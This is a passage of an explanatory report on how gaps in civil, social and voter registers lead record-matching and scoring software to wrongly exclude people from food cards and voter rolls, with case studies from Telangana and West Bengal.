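# How gaps in identity, address and registry data cause AI systems to fail in Africa and South Asia

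## Population registers and how AI systems use them

Governments, lenders and relief agencies in Africa and South Asia use software to help decide who gets subsidised food, a pension, a loan or a rescue boat. The software relies on registers, which are official lists of people, households, properties or events. These lists are often incomplete or out of date. Officials in Hyderabad, in southern India, refused subsidised food to Bismillah Bee, now a 67-year-old widow, because a state computer system listed her husband as a car owner. He pulled a rickshaw, and the family had never owned a car. The system had confused him with a man with a similar name, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024).

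Governments rarely keep one master list of people. The birth registrar, the ID authority, the tax office and the vehicle licensing department each keep their own list for their own purposes, so software that has to assess a person as a whole combines whatever records these offices hold.

### What the registers hold and how complete they are

Civil registration is the official recording of births, deaths and marriages. The United Nations defines it as "continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal", as cited by UNECA (2024), the UN's economic commission for Africa. A birth entry establishes a person's name, age and parentage. A death entry lets relatives claim an inheritance or a survivor's pension, and shows that the dead person's identity should no longer be used. In South Korea and Türkiye, registering a death also sends the information to other public and private databases, according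 to *Registering All Deaths and Causes of Deaths* (2025), a review by ESCAP, the UN commission for Asia and the Pacific. Without such a link, dead people stay on pension and ration lists until somebody removes them.

UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) reported that 77 percent of children under five worldwide have had their births registered, which leaves about 150 million unregistered. The share is 78 percent in Central and Southern Asia and 51 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, where 90 million of the unregistered children live. Within sub-Saharan Africa, it ranges from 88 percent in Southern Africa to 41 percent in both Eastern and Middle Africa. Another 50 million children are registered but have no birth certificate, which leaves them in effectively the same position as unregistered children when an office requires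 one. The United Nations' *Statistical Annex I and II* (2026) still gives 150 million unregistered children worldwide and 51 percent registration in sub-Saharan Africa, and notes that progress has slowed over the past decade.

Death registration is weaker, especially in Africa. Between 2013 and 2018, African registrars recorded about 921,000 of some 9.3 million deaths a year, or one in ten, according to World Health Organization figures in Down To Earth's *Only 10% deaths in Africa are registered*. There is little sign of improvement since. The United Nations counted nine sub-Saharan countries where at least 75 percent of deaths were registered in 2015, and nine in 2024. Registration has improved faster in Asia. ESCAP's *New estimates* (2026) estimates that 88.8 percent of deaths in Asia and the Pacific were registered in 2023, up from 74.3 percent in 2018, with 3.7 million deaths a year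 still unrecorded. The region includes China and Japan as well as South Asia, so the average overstates registration in some countries. Bangladesh registered under 10 percent of deaths in 2015 and 43 percent by 2024.

These percentages are shares of all deaths, a total that a country with a poor register does not know. Our World in Data's *Share of deaths registered* averages three modelled estimates of expected deaths, which tend to diverge in countries whose registers barely function. ESCAP asks readers to treat its national figures as a general indication only. Bangladesh's 43 percent is better read as "somewhat under half".

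A foundational ID is a general-purpose identity scheme, such as India's Aadhaar, on which other services rely. Nearly all such schemes record name, date of birth and sex, and at least 152 also collect biometrics, most often fingerprints and face images, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* (ID4D stands for Identification for Development). The purpose is to identify each person uniquely. Aadhaar does not record whether a person is poor, and several Indian states have since bought other software to check eligibility.

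About 800 million people, roughly one in ten, have no ID, and most of them live in sub-Saharan Africa and in low-income countries. Eichholtzer (2026) presented this figure, the World Bank's latest, on the bank's behalf in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and a billion in 2017. Nearly all adults outside Africa now have ID. *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*, Biometric Update's trade-press summary of the bank's 2025 survey of financial habits, reports that 95 percent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have ID, though in eight African countries fewer than 70 percent do.

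The World Bank's 800 million and UNICEF's 150 million overlap, so they should not be added together. The World Bank relies mainly on survey answers for adults but uses UNICEF's birth-registration rates for children, so a "child without ID" in its count is a child whose birth was not registered. In the bank's 2021 round, such children made up more than half of everyone without ID. Lacking a birth registration also makes it harder to get an ID later, since at least 90 of 175 countries require every applicant to produce a birth certificate. When the World Bank asked adults without ID in low-income countries why they had none, 46 percent named the required documents, 44 percent the distance to a registration point and 40 percent the cost.

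A social registry is a database of households and their living conditions, which governments use to decide who qualifies for benefits. Enumerators collect the data door to door, or clerks add households that come forward. A typical entry records who lives in the dwelling, its type of roof and toilet, and the family's assets. The registry's completeness depends on how many households the enumerators reached, and its entries become less accurate with time. If a household splits up or loses its earner the week after the visit, its entry stays unchanged until the next round.

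An address system gives each dwelling a street name, number or code that a stranger can find. Ambulance dispatchers and lenders need one, as do geocoding programs, which turn a written or spoken address into a point on a map. In many villages and informal settlements, people direct visitors by landmark instead. Land tenure documents are separate from addresses, but they give some idea of how rarely official records link people to places. The United Nations estimates that 43 percent of adults worldwide hold official tenure documents, compared with 15 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Women are much less likely than men to hold them.

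A census counts everybody on one date. It mainly produces totals, such as how many people of each age live in a district. Planners use these totals to divide budgets, and relief agencies use them to estimate how many people a flood has affected. According to the United Nations, by 2024, 73 percent of sub-Saharan countries and 79 percent of those in Central and Southern Asia had held a census within the previous ten years, compared with 87 percent worldwide. Kenya held one in 2019 and Bangladesh in 2022. India last completed a census in 2011, Nigeria in 2006 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984, so a large majority of Congolese have never been counted in one.

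Household surveys question a small sample of families in detail, including about what they eat and spend. Engineers use the answers as ground truth, the directly measured facts for training or checking a model. A formula that predicts poverty can be no more current than the survey it is based on. Funding for this work is uncertain. The United Nations counted 17 sub-Saharan countries with a fully funded national statistical plan in 2024 and five in 2025.

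Tax, payroll and credit records mainly cover the earnings and debts of people who have formal jobs or have already borrowed. A market trader who keeps her savings in cash may appear in none of them. The United Nations' tables on small manufacturers give a rough indication of the scale of this gap. On average, 19 percent of these businesses in sub-Saharan Africa and 32 percent in Southern Asia had a loan or credit line, though some of the underlying surveys date back to 2006. A business that has never borrowed has no repayments on record, which leaves a lender's model with what the industry calls a thin file, a history too short to score in the usual way.

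### Four kinds of gap

The faults in these registers come in four kinds.

- Absent records: nobody registered a girl's birth, so at eighteen she has no certificate with which to apply for an ID.
- Out-of-date records: a man lost his government job three years ago, and the payroll file still lists him.
- Inconsistent records: the same woman is Lakshmi, born in 1961, on her ration card and Laxmi, born on 1 January 1963, on her voter card.
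- Records attached to the wrong person: one man's car appears under another man's name.

A wrong entry does not always show which kind of fault caused it. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, found that a government database of families in the state of Haryana listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. A false death can come from a typing error or from a real death recorded against the wrong name, and each needs a different repair. Better matching software might have prevented the second kind of error, but it would not help a girl who has no birth certificate.

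These kinds of error also differ in how easily an official can notice them. A search for a missing record returns nothing, and anyone who compares two cards can see a misspelling. But a car listed on the wrong man's file looks the same as one listed on the right man's, and an official who has been told that the computer is accurate has no particular reason to doubt the entry.

### From record to decision

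Most systems that use these registers follow the same steps. Suppose Rukhsana Begum, an invented applicant, asks for a food card.

1. Collect. A clerk or enumerator takes down her name, age, address and household. If nobody visits her street, or she has no papers to show, there is no record. Absent records arise at this step.
2. Digitise. A typist copies the form, or a program reads a scan of it. "Rukhsana" becomes "Ruksana"; a name in Urdu or Telugu script goes into Latin letters by whatever spelling the typist prefers; and since she knows only the year of her birth, the typist enters 1 January. Most inconsistencies arise here.
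3. Link. The office wants to know whether she owns a car or draws a salary, but the vehicle and payroll files may carry no ID number in common with hers. Entity resolution software compares names, dates and addresses to judge whether records refer to the same person. A missed match treats her own records as those of different people. A false match treats someone else's record as hers, and this is how the wrong person's car gets onto a file.
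4. Score. A formula or model turns what it has into a number: the likelihood that two records belong together, an estimate of her income, her chance of repaying a loan. Stale facts do their damage here, because a wage that her son earned in 2021 counts the same as one he earns today.
5. Apply a threshold. The threshold is the score above which the system treats a match or a prediction as true. No new gap enters at this point. Somebody picks a number.
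6. Decide. An official, or the program itself, grants or refuses the card. Much depends on what the office does when a record is missing or two records conflict: it can pay while it checks, or refuse until she proves her case.
7. Appeal. Rukhsana has to show that the file is wrong, and the original gap comes back, because the proof she needs may be the very paper she lacked at the start.

No single step causes records to go out of date. A record starts to age as soon as the clerk completes it, so if data is collected once and then used to make decisions for ten years, the system will make more errors from outdated records every year, even if nobody has made a mistake.

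When something goes wrong, the fifth and sixth steps deserve separate attention because they involve choices. A misspelt name is a fault in the data, but someone has to choose a threshold low enough for "Ruksana Begam" across town to count as the same woman, or a rule that leaves an applicant hungry while the office investigates. Agencies often describe the results of such choices as a data problem, though the data are only partly responsible.

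### Exclusion and inclusion error

Two measures describe how often such a system is wrong. Exclusion error is the share of people entitled to something whom the system leaves out. Inclusion error is the share of people not entitled to it whom the system lets in. Take 10,000 imaginary households that apply for a food card, 4,000 of them entitled to one:

| | System lets in | System leaves out | Total |
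|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 3,400 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Not entitled | 1,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 |

The exclusion error is 600 out of 4,000 entitled families, or 15 percent, and the inclusion error is 1,200 out of 6,000 families who are not entitled, or 20 percent. An agency could also truthfully report that its system got 82 percent of cases right, but that figure does not show how many entitled families were excluded.

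The choice of denominator causes much confusion. Many writers on welfare divide the 1,200 by everyone who received a card (4,600), which gives an inclusion error of 26 percent from the same table. An audit that re-examines only the refusals will find 600 wrong ones among 5,400, about 11 percent. This rate is useful, but it is not the exclusion error. It is lower than the exclusion error here only because so many applicants were ineligible.

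If the data stay the same, moving the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. Suppose the agency makes the test stricter, and it now admits 3,000 entitled households and 600 others. Inclusion error halves to 10 percent, but exclusion error rises to 25 percent. Better records can reduce both errors at once, which a new threshold can't do. Choosing which error to accept is a political decision, because a family wrongly refused loses its food, while wrongly admitting a family uses some of the government's rice.

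The table also leaves out anyone who never applied. If another 500 entitled households did not apply because they had no ID, the system has failed 1,100 of 4,500 entitled households, or 24 percent, while its logs still show 15 percent. Missing records cause this kind of exclusion, and no check of the system's past decisions will reveal it. The excluded people have to be found directly, usually with a household survey.

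### What counts as AI

Officials and vendors use the term "AI" loosely. They apply it to entity resolution software, which matches records using weights that engineers set by hand or that the software learns from examples. They also apply it to linear regression, a statistical method much older than computers. A proxy means test usually uses linear regression to estimate a household's income or consumption from visible things such as the roof, the toilet or a radio. It multiplies each trait by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kenya uses such a test to set health premiums for people without a payslip.

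Biometric recognition compares a new fingerprint or face image with a stored one and returns a similarity score. It is usually used for authentication, which means checking that a person is who they claim to be. Most current face recognition uses deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Deep learning is also the usual method for identifying buildings in satellite images.

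Some systems also apply fixed rules, which involve no learning or prediction. The Indian state of Telangana, for example, bars any family with a four-wheeled vehicle from a food card. A clerk with a list could apply that rule. The only part of the state's system that can fairly be called AI is the part that works out who owns the vehicle.

A fixed rule wrongly refuses someone only when the record or the rule itself is wrong. A regression's estimate of a family's income, however, can be far off even when every fact on file is true, because two households with the same kind of roof and radio may have very different incomes.

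## Matching records that share no identity number

Telangana's ban on car owners is easy to apply once an official knows who owns each car, but the state's system does not use a common number to connect the vehicle register with the list of food cards. The state has presented this as an advantage. In October 2018, about three weeks after India's Supreme Court restricted the uses of Aadhaar, senior Telangana civil servant Jayesh Ranjan offered the central government a system that linked very large datasets "without depending on any unique ID", according to The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). The system, Samagra Vedika, matches records using names, addresses and any other details a department recorded.

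### Why exact comparison fails

The simplest way to link two files is to pair records whose names agree letter for letter, but even a small spelling difference causes a missed match. Amnesty International gives the example of one record with the name N Radha Murali Krishna and another with N Radha Muralee Krishna.

Names differ between records in more than spelling. Many Telugu speakers put the family name first and shorten it to an initial, so it may appear in full on a land deed, move to the end on a passport and be missing from an electricity bill. Murali Krishna can be written as one word or two. Transliteration adds more variants. Syed is also written Sayed or Saiyad, and Mohammed becomes Mohd or Md when the box on the form is short. Addresses vary even more. One clerk copies a house number with its slashes and hyphens, another writes "behind the mosque", and a third uses the colony's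 old name. According to the blog of ISB, an Indian business school, people queue at government service centres every day to sort out such discrepancies.

### Scoring a pair of records

Entity resolution software tolerates these differences by scoring how similar two records are. For example, officials refused Bismillah Bee a food card based on a program's search for a vehicle belonging to her husband, Syed Ali. Nobody outside the state government and its contractor knows exactly how the program did this, but the standard method has six steps.

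The program first cleans the records by putting all the text into one alphabet, stripping the punctuation, expanding Md to Mohammed and splitting each address into house number, street and locality. This can throw away useful information. If the rules remove honorifics, Syed Ali becomes Ali, a name many other men share.

The next step is blocking, which limits the comparison to records that share some rough feature, such as a district and the first letter of a name. Without it, the program would have to compare every possible pair. According to Amnesty International, Telangana had more than 380 million records to work with. That makes about 72 quadrillion pairs, and a computer that compared a billion of them a second would need more than two years. But the program never compares records in different blocks, however similar they are. If the block depends on the first letter, it won't compare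 N Ramesh with Ramesh Naidu, even if both names belong to the same person.

Within a block, the program compares the records field by field. One common measure counts the letters someone would have to add, remove or change to turn one name into the other. Murali and Muralee are two edits apart, while Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali are six apart, counting the space. Another measure counts shared words. Because people often leave out a middle name, engineers may set the program to ignore a missing word. It then correctly joins Radha Krishna to Radha Murali Krishna, but it also treats Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali as a complete match and merges the records of two different people.

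Scoring combines the field comparisons into one number for each pair, and the threshold determines which pairs count as the same person. The last step, clustering, groups the records that supposedly belong to one person. It can group records that scored badly against each other. For example, an electricity bill in the name of S Ali may match both Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali, and some clustering methods would then put all three records in one profile, along with the car.

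### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold for a match produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Amnesty International points out that a threshold of zero would match every pair and an infinite one would match none. Which error harms a family depends on how the agency uses the match. When it searches for disqualifying property, a false match leads to a wrongful refusal, while a missed match lets a car owner keep receiving subsidised rice. When an agency requires a match before it will recognise someone, as election officials do when they look for a voter in an old roll, a missed match leads to a wrongful refusal and a false match lets an ineligible person through.

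Engineers often choose a threshold by weighting each type of error by how bad it is. If a wrongful refusal counts as nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, the program should flag a pair of records only when they are at least 90 percent likely to be a true match. If the two errors count equally, 50 percent is enough. A finance department that counts only its own spending would reach the perverse conclusion that it should flag everybody, because every wrongful refusal saves it money.

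David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, made a milder version of this argument to the Pulitzer Center's reporters. He said that a government that has paid for such software has to show that it finds enough fraud to justify the price, which gives the government a reason to tolerate false matches. This incentive is plausible, but it is not evidence of where Telangana set its threshold, which the state has not disclosed.

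### How much a shared name is worth

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, published a method for deciding how much each field should count. It needs two probabilities per field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Misspellings and house moves keep it below 1.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It depends mostly on how common the value is.

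When the field agrees, the pair's score rises by log₂(m/u). When it disagrees, the score changes by log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each one-point increase doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person.

Suppose m is 0.9 for names. Agreement on a rare name, with a u of 0.01, adds log₂(90), or about 6.5 points. Agreement on a common name, with a u of 0.05, adds log₂(18), or about 4.2 points. A program that ignores how common a name is may give both 6.5 points, which overstates the odds of a match fivefold for the common name.

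That matters because the odds start so low. Imagine a vehicle register with a million owners, and a man who is certainly one of them. The odds that any particular entry is his are about one in a million, so the evidence has to reach about 20 points before a match is as likely as not. Suppose four fields agree, with these invented values:

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
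| Name, if rare | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Name, if common | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Father's name | 0.85 | 0.02 | 42.5 | 5.4 |
| Locality | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 5.3 |
| Year of birth | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 |

With a rare name, the four ratios multiply to about 6.9 million, and the match is 87 percent likely to be correct. With a common name, they multiply to about 1.4 million, and the probability falls to 58 percent. But few rickshaw pullers own a car. If only one in ten men like him appears in the vehicle register, the probability for a common name drops from 58 percent to 12 percent.

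Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the fields are independent, and often they aren't. In a neighbourhood where most families draw on the same small stock of names, two unrelated men who share a name are also more likely to have fathers who share one. Guessed birthdays cause a similar problem. If clerks have entered 1 January for a fifth of the people on file, two strangers will share a day and month about 4 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent if birthdays were spread evenly. False matches should therefore be more frequent among people with common names and no birth certificate, though nobody has measured whether that happened in Telangana.

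### Small error rates and billions of pairs

A false-match rate that looks negligible for a single pair can affect many families when a program compares two whole registers. Suppose a state checks 9 million food cards against 1 million cars, and blocking reduces the 9 trillion possible pairs to 9 billion. If the program wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, it attaches 90,000 cars to the wrong families. If 100,000 cardholders really own a car and the program finds 95,000 of them, nearly half of its 185,000 matches are false, even though it judged more than 99.99 percent of the pairs correctly.

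False matches become a bigger problem as registers grow. If both registers double in size, there are four times as many pairs of records that the program could wrongly match, but only about twice as many true matches to find.

Searching more registers also raises the risk of wrongly disqualifying a family when a single hit is enough to do so. If ten registers each wrongly tag 0.5 percent of families, and the errors are independent, 4.9 percent of families will have at least one wrong tag. Large households are at greater risk because the program searches for each adult's name.

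### Samagra Vedika in the food scheme

Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed Samagra Vedika, which began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state began testing it in the food scheme that year and was using it for most welfare programmes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center. The system searches up to 30 government databases, including records of vehicles, land, electricity connections and pensions. Amnesty International concluded from material the state presented to the World Bank that the system compares names and addresses, as well as dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names where a database has them.

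A reporter for The Reporters' Collective watched an official type in the names of a well-known athlete and the athlete's father. Within seconds, a wall screen showed 12 records, including exam results, a passport and vehicle ownership. The official then brought up a sibling who he said the athlete had never declared to the government. A well-known athlete with this many records is an easy subject. A rickshaw puller has left far fewer, so the program has less information with which to catch a wrong match.

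To qualify for a food card, a family must have no car and an annual income below 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a city. It also must not own a business, such as a shop or rice mill, or have a member with a regular job. Samagra Vedika searches for records showing that a family breaks any of these conditions, and if it finds a close enough match, it tags the family as ineligible. Officials must consult it before they decide. They can overrule it only if they supply reasons and evidence, so agreeing with it takes less work.

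Officials cancelled Bee's card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years and then refused it in 2021 on the ground that her family owned a car. The program had wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, saying the family's income was too high, which the Pulitzer Center's reporters found to be untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card. The false match explains the 2021 refusal, but officials were responsible for the four-year delay and the second refusal.

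Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman, applied in 2018 and was also refused in 2021 because of a car. Her family had none, and her husband could not have driven one because polio had paralysed his left leg. In June 2021 the state had announced that revenue inspectors would verify 497,000 pending applications, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021). Bismillah Bee says nobody came to her house.

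Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and refused 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused the cancellations of 2014 and 2015, because the state had not yet built it. The number of later cancellations it caused is unknown.

SQ Masood, an activist at ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. The Telangana High Court dismissed his petition because the government had lifted its pandemic lockdown. He appealed, and two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016 (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, 2022). According to the petition, there were 1.9 million such cards. The judges also told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, it had made before the cancellations.

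Their written order does not mention software. At the hearing, Masood's lawyer had blamed a computer algorithm and wrong Aadhaar entries, according to The News Minute. A wrong Aadhaar number is a different fault from a false match on a name, so even by the petitioner's account the cancellations had more than one cause.

### What the re-verification measured

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The figures don't show that 7.5 percent is the minimum share of cards wrongly cancelled, as the Pulitzer Center's reporters took it to be.

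The applicants were self-selected, and equal to about a quarter of the households that had lost a card. People who knew they were entitled had more reason to apply, which would make the approval rate higher than it would be across all cancelled cards. But some wronged families must have moved away, lost members or never heard about the review. The count was also incomplete because 286,165 applications were still waiting, and those may not have turned out like the ones already processed.

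Approval is also an imperfect sign of an earlier mistake. If officials judged families by their present circumstances, they would reject a household that had lost its card unfairly in 2016 but had a salary by 2022, and approve one that had lost its card rightly but had since become poor. Officials could also repeat an error, as they did with Bee. The total number of approvals does not show how many cards were lost to false matches, wrong Aadhaar numbers or clerks' mistakes.

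The firmest figure is the 15,471 households that the state accepted as eligible after cutting them off, which is 0.8 percent of 1.9 million. If the 7.5 percent rate held for every cancelled card, the number would be about 143,000. The evidence doesn't show whether the true number lies between these figures, let alone where. Officials could have got a better answer from a much smaller exercise. Visiting every household in a random sample of 1,000 cancelled cards would have let them estimate a rate near 7.5 percent to within about 1.6 percentage points.

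Other reports do little to narrow the range. Parasa (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, cited one local press report that the state had cancelled 95,040 cards in Medchal district and another that it had restored about 983 after verification. If both figures refer to Medchal, the state restored only about 1 percent of the cancelled cards, but the second figure may cover a different area.

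### The state's defence

Telangana's government has said that it attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases and has corrected most of these errors. That does not contradict the 7.5 percent, which is based on successful applications from families who had lost their cards for any reason, not just wrong tags. An error rate below 5 percent could still mean as many as 93,000 households if it applied to the 1.86 million cancellations.

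Officials have given other figures. Ranjan said in 2019 that from one name he could produce a person's "entire digital footprint at about 96% accuracy". In January 2024 he told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the system filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before. At best, the 95 percent figure describes inclusion error, the acceptance of ineligible families, and a program could achieve it while still refusing a fifth of eligible families. The state has also claimed both that the technology "never misses the right match" and that it keeps false positives to a minimum. With records this inconsistent, a threshold low enough to catch every true match would also let in many false ones.

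Ranjan also said the investigation had highlighted only one genuine applicant whom the system had excluded. But the Supreme Court petition lists about ten wrongful exclusions, and the reporters visited three of those families and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had tagged them wrongly.

His better argument is that the old system allowed corruption, because in-person verification depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and open to misuse. India's welfare schemes do have a long history of officials diverting subsidies and applicants lying about their circumstances, and a local official who can refuse a food card can ask for a bribe. A program that applies the same test to everyone removes some of that power and also finds car owners whom a bribed inspector would have passed.

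But the software left middlemen plenty of opportunities. Applicants still needed income certificates, and activists told South First that brokers had exploited people trying to get them. The activists said that "360-degree software" then rejected thousands of applicants anyway, without anybody making inquiries in the field. Masood complains that people could once get an answer from a local official, but now the officials don't know it themselves. Ranjan says that departments have tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". The state could strengthen its case considerably by publishing those tests, including how many eligible families the system had flagged.

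### Amnesty International's attempted audit

Amnesty International spent a year trying to test the software from outside. The state refused to release the source code, saying Posidex had rights over it, so the researchers turned to EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They planned to run it on invented records, knowing in advance which ones matched, and to vary the number of true matches. This would have let them count its errors and check whether particular groups were affected more than others. Earlier requests under India's Right to Information Act had shown them roughly how the state's data were laid out, which helped them design realistic records.

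The researchers never ran the test because access to EntityMatch cost too much. Amnesty International says a buyer may also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could prevent researchers from publishing their findings. Posidex did not reply when the organisation wrote to it before publication. According to The Reporters' Collective, state officials agreed to give a journalist a demonstration but gave him a presentation instead.

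Even a completed audit would have left important questions open. EntityMatch is not identical to Samagra Vedika, and the results would have depended on the threshold and cleaning rules, which the researchers would have had to guess. They could have found out whether EntityMatch tends to confuse names like Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali, but learning how many families lost food because of such errors would still require the state's own match records and visits to the households. Other states, including Haryana with its family database, have introduced similar systems, and the same obstacle is likely to arise there.

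### New cards in 2025 and 2026

Telangana had 8,995,282 food cards when a new state government took office in December 2023, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*. The government was still using Samagra Vedika for new applications the following month, South First reported. A year later it invited another round of applications, and by July 2025 it had received more than 2.8 million. Officials had approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391, according to right-to-information figures reported by Murthy (2025) in *Telangana*. Rejections were only 4 percent of decisions, but about 2.4 million applications had no recorded decision. Families go without subsidised food while their applications are pending, just as they would after a refusal.

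The total had risen to 9.56 million cards by July 2025, according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). A year later it was 10,542,188, covering almost 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). That is 17 percent more than in December 2023, and enough for about nine in ten of the households that the state counted in late 2024. The increase does not prove that the earlier cancellations were wrong, since the new government set out to cover more people, and families grow and divide. Some of the new cardholders may be families who lost a card years ago, but the totals do not separate them from first-time applicants.

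The state has also brought back home visits, in which officials check new applicants' details, including whether they have a vehicle and what their electricity bills show, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. Such a visit could have quickly cleared up Bee's case. It is unclear whether officials still run applicants' names through Samagra Vedika, or which result counts if the program shows a car and the inspector finds none.

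Existing cardholders had until 31 July 2026 to complete an electronic identity check. Reddy (2026) reported in *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug* that the state has also printed waterproof cards with QR codes for them. These measures help confirm that a card belongs to the person holding it, but they do not correct a vehicle record that the software has attached to the wrong family.

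## Using a digitised old voter roll to decide who is genuine

Officials in Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a food card because software had found a false match. Software failed in the opposite way in West Bengal, in eastern India, where it could not cleanly link millions of voters to a voter roll from 2002. The state government has since used the revised roll to decide who keeps subsidised food.

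On 24 June 2025, the Election Commission of India, which runs elections and keeps the voter rolls, announced a Special Intensive Revision (SIR) that would require almost every voter to register again. The Commission's reasons, as quoted by The Reporters' Collective, included fast-growing cities, frequent migration, unreported deaths and the names of foreign illegal immigrants on the rolls. Even Gupta (2026), who attacks the revision at length in *India's SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action*, accepts that bloated rolls and missing voters are old problems.

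The revision began in the state of Bihar. Voters missing from the state's 2003 roll had to prove their eligibility with documents from a list that at first left out both Aadhaar and the Commission's own voter card, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Supreme Court ordered the Commission to accept Aadhaar that September. For the second phase, which covered West Bengal and 11 other states and territories, the Commission added a shortcut called mapping, under which voters who could point to an entry for themselves or an older relative on the rolls of 2002 to 2004 would need no documents. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar said the burden of proof was "shifting from the citizens to the database".

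### Turning a Bengali roll into English text

Suppose Anita Xalxo, an invented voter, names her father as her link to the 2002 roll. Xalxo is a common surname among the Oraon, a tribal community, and most Oraon families spell it that way in English. The roll gives her father's name in Bengali script. Because the roll is older than Aadhaar, the software has to find him by his name, age and place in the family.

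One program reads the scanned page, and another converts the Bengali letters into English letters by sound, which gives Anita's father's name as Khalkho. A booth-level officer, the official who handles voters' forms in one neighbourhood, types Anita's new form into the Commission's system, ERONET, with the spelling Xalxo. ERONET compares the two names and reports a mismatch.

The Reporters' Collective found this happening to real people named Xalxo. It also happened to people whose families had shortened Mohammed to Md or Sheikh to Sk since 2002. Krishnan reports in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* that Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court his son had come under suspicion because Banerjee is the English form of Bandopadhyay. Most people in Bengal know that the two are the same name.

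The Commission did not test the quality of the conversion in each state. "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate", a senior election official told The Reporters' Collective. Even 95% accuracy would have caused problems, because each link depends on several fields. If a link depends on three fields and any misreading raises a flag, an error rate of 6 percent per field would flag 17 percent of voters whose records are correct, and an error rate of 16 percent would flag 41 percent. These are the shares that the software flagged in West Bengal and in Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, respectively. The real checks would have let some misreadings pass, so the match does not prove that reading errors caused the flags, but such errors alone could produce flags on that scale.

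West Bengal's draft roll of 16 December 2025 listed 3.2 million people as "unmapped", with no link to the 2002 roll, and on 27 December officials began summoning them to hearings. Two days later the state's chief electoral office admitted in an internal letter to "sporadic errors in conversion of the 2002 electoral rolls into CSV", a simple table format. Some of the people summoned had been on the paper roll all along. Officers could now look them up by hand and tell them not to come, though one in Nadia district said he was still calling everybody.

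### The five checks

ERONET also tested the links it had found. The Commission called any failure a "logical discrepancy". Each of the five rules can catch an error in the records, but each can also catch an ordinary family:

| Rule: the software flags a voter if | Record error that trips it | Family that trips it |
|---|---|---|
| More than six voters name the same ancestor | A false match merges two men with the same name | Seven surviving children name their father |
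| The age gap with a parent is outside 15 to 45 years | A misread or guessed age | A man had his last child at 50 |
| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | A misread age, or a link to the wrong relative | A grandmother and a mother each gave birth at 18 |
| The relative's name differs from the old entry | Transliteration, abbreviation or a poor scan | A relative changed her name when she married |
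| The voter's gender does not fit the name | A slip in the box for sex | Parents chose a name that both sexes use, such as Kiran |

Ages are easy to get wrong. The Bengali numeral 4 looks like an 8, so a program that confuses the two could record a 40-year-old father as 80.

The age rules also conflict. The second rule allows a parent to be only 15 years older than the child, so a grandparent can be only 30 years older than the voter. The third rule then flags the family, even though both parent-child links pass the second rule.

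The rules are a reasonable enough way to choose entries for a second look. Someone planting false voters might attach a dozen of them to a stranger's entry, and the first rule would find them. But a voter who fails a check may still meet the legal requirements of being a citizen, an adult and a resident. The five checks are fixed rules, like Telangana's ban on car owners. Any AI used is in the programs that read the old pages and convert the names.

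The Commission already had reason to be wary of relying on software to flag suspect voters. During the Bihar revision it had stopped using software to find duplicate voters, and it told the Supreme Court that "the strength and accuracy of the results were variable" and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

### From flag to deletion

The published counts come from different stages of the revision, and they measure different things.

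| Date | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Flagged voters, Madhya Pradesh | 23.5 million (41 percent) |
| Mid-December 2025 | Flagged voters, West Bengal | 13.1 million (17 percent) |
| 2 January 2026 | Flagged voters, West Bengal | 9.5 million |
| 24 January 2026 | Hearing notices for flagged and unmapped voters, West Bengal | Over 15 million |
| 23 March 2026 | Cases that judicial officers had decided, West Bengal | 3.2 million |
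| Before the April 2026 election | Exclusions after adjudication, West Bengal | About 2.7 million |
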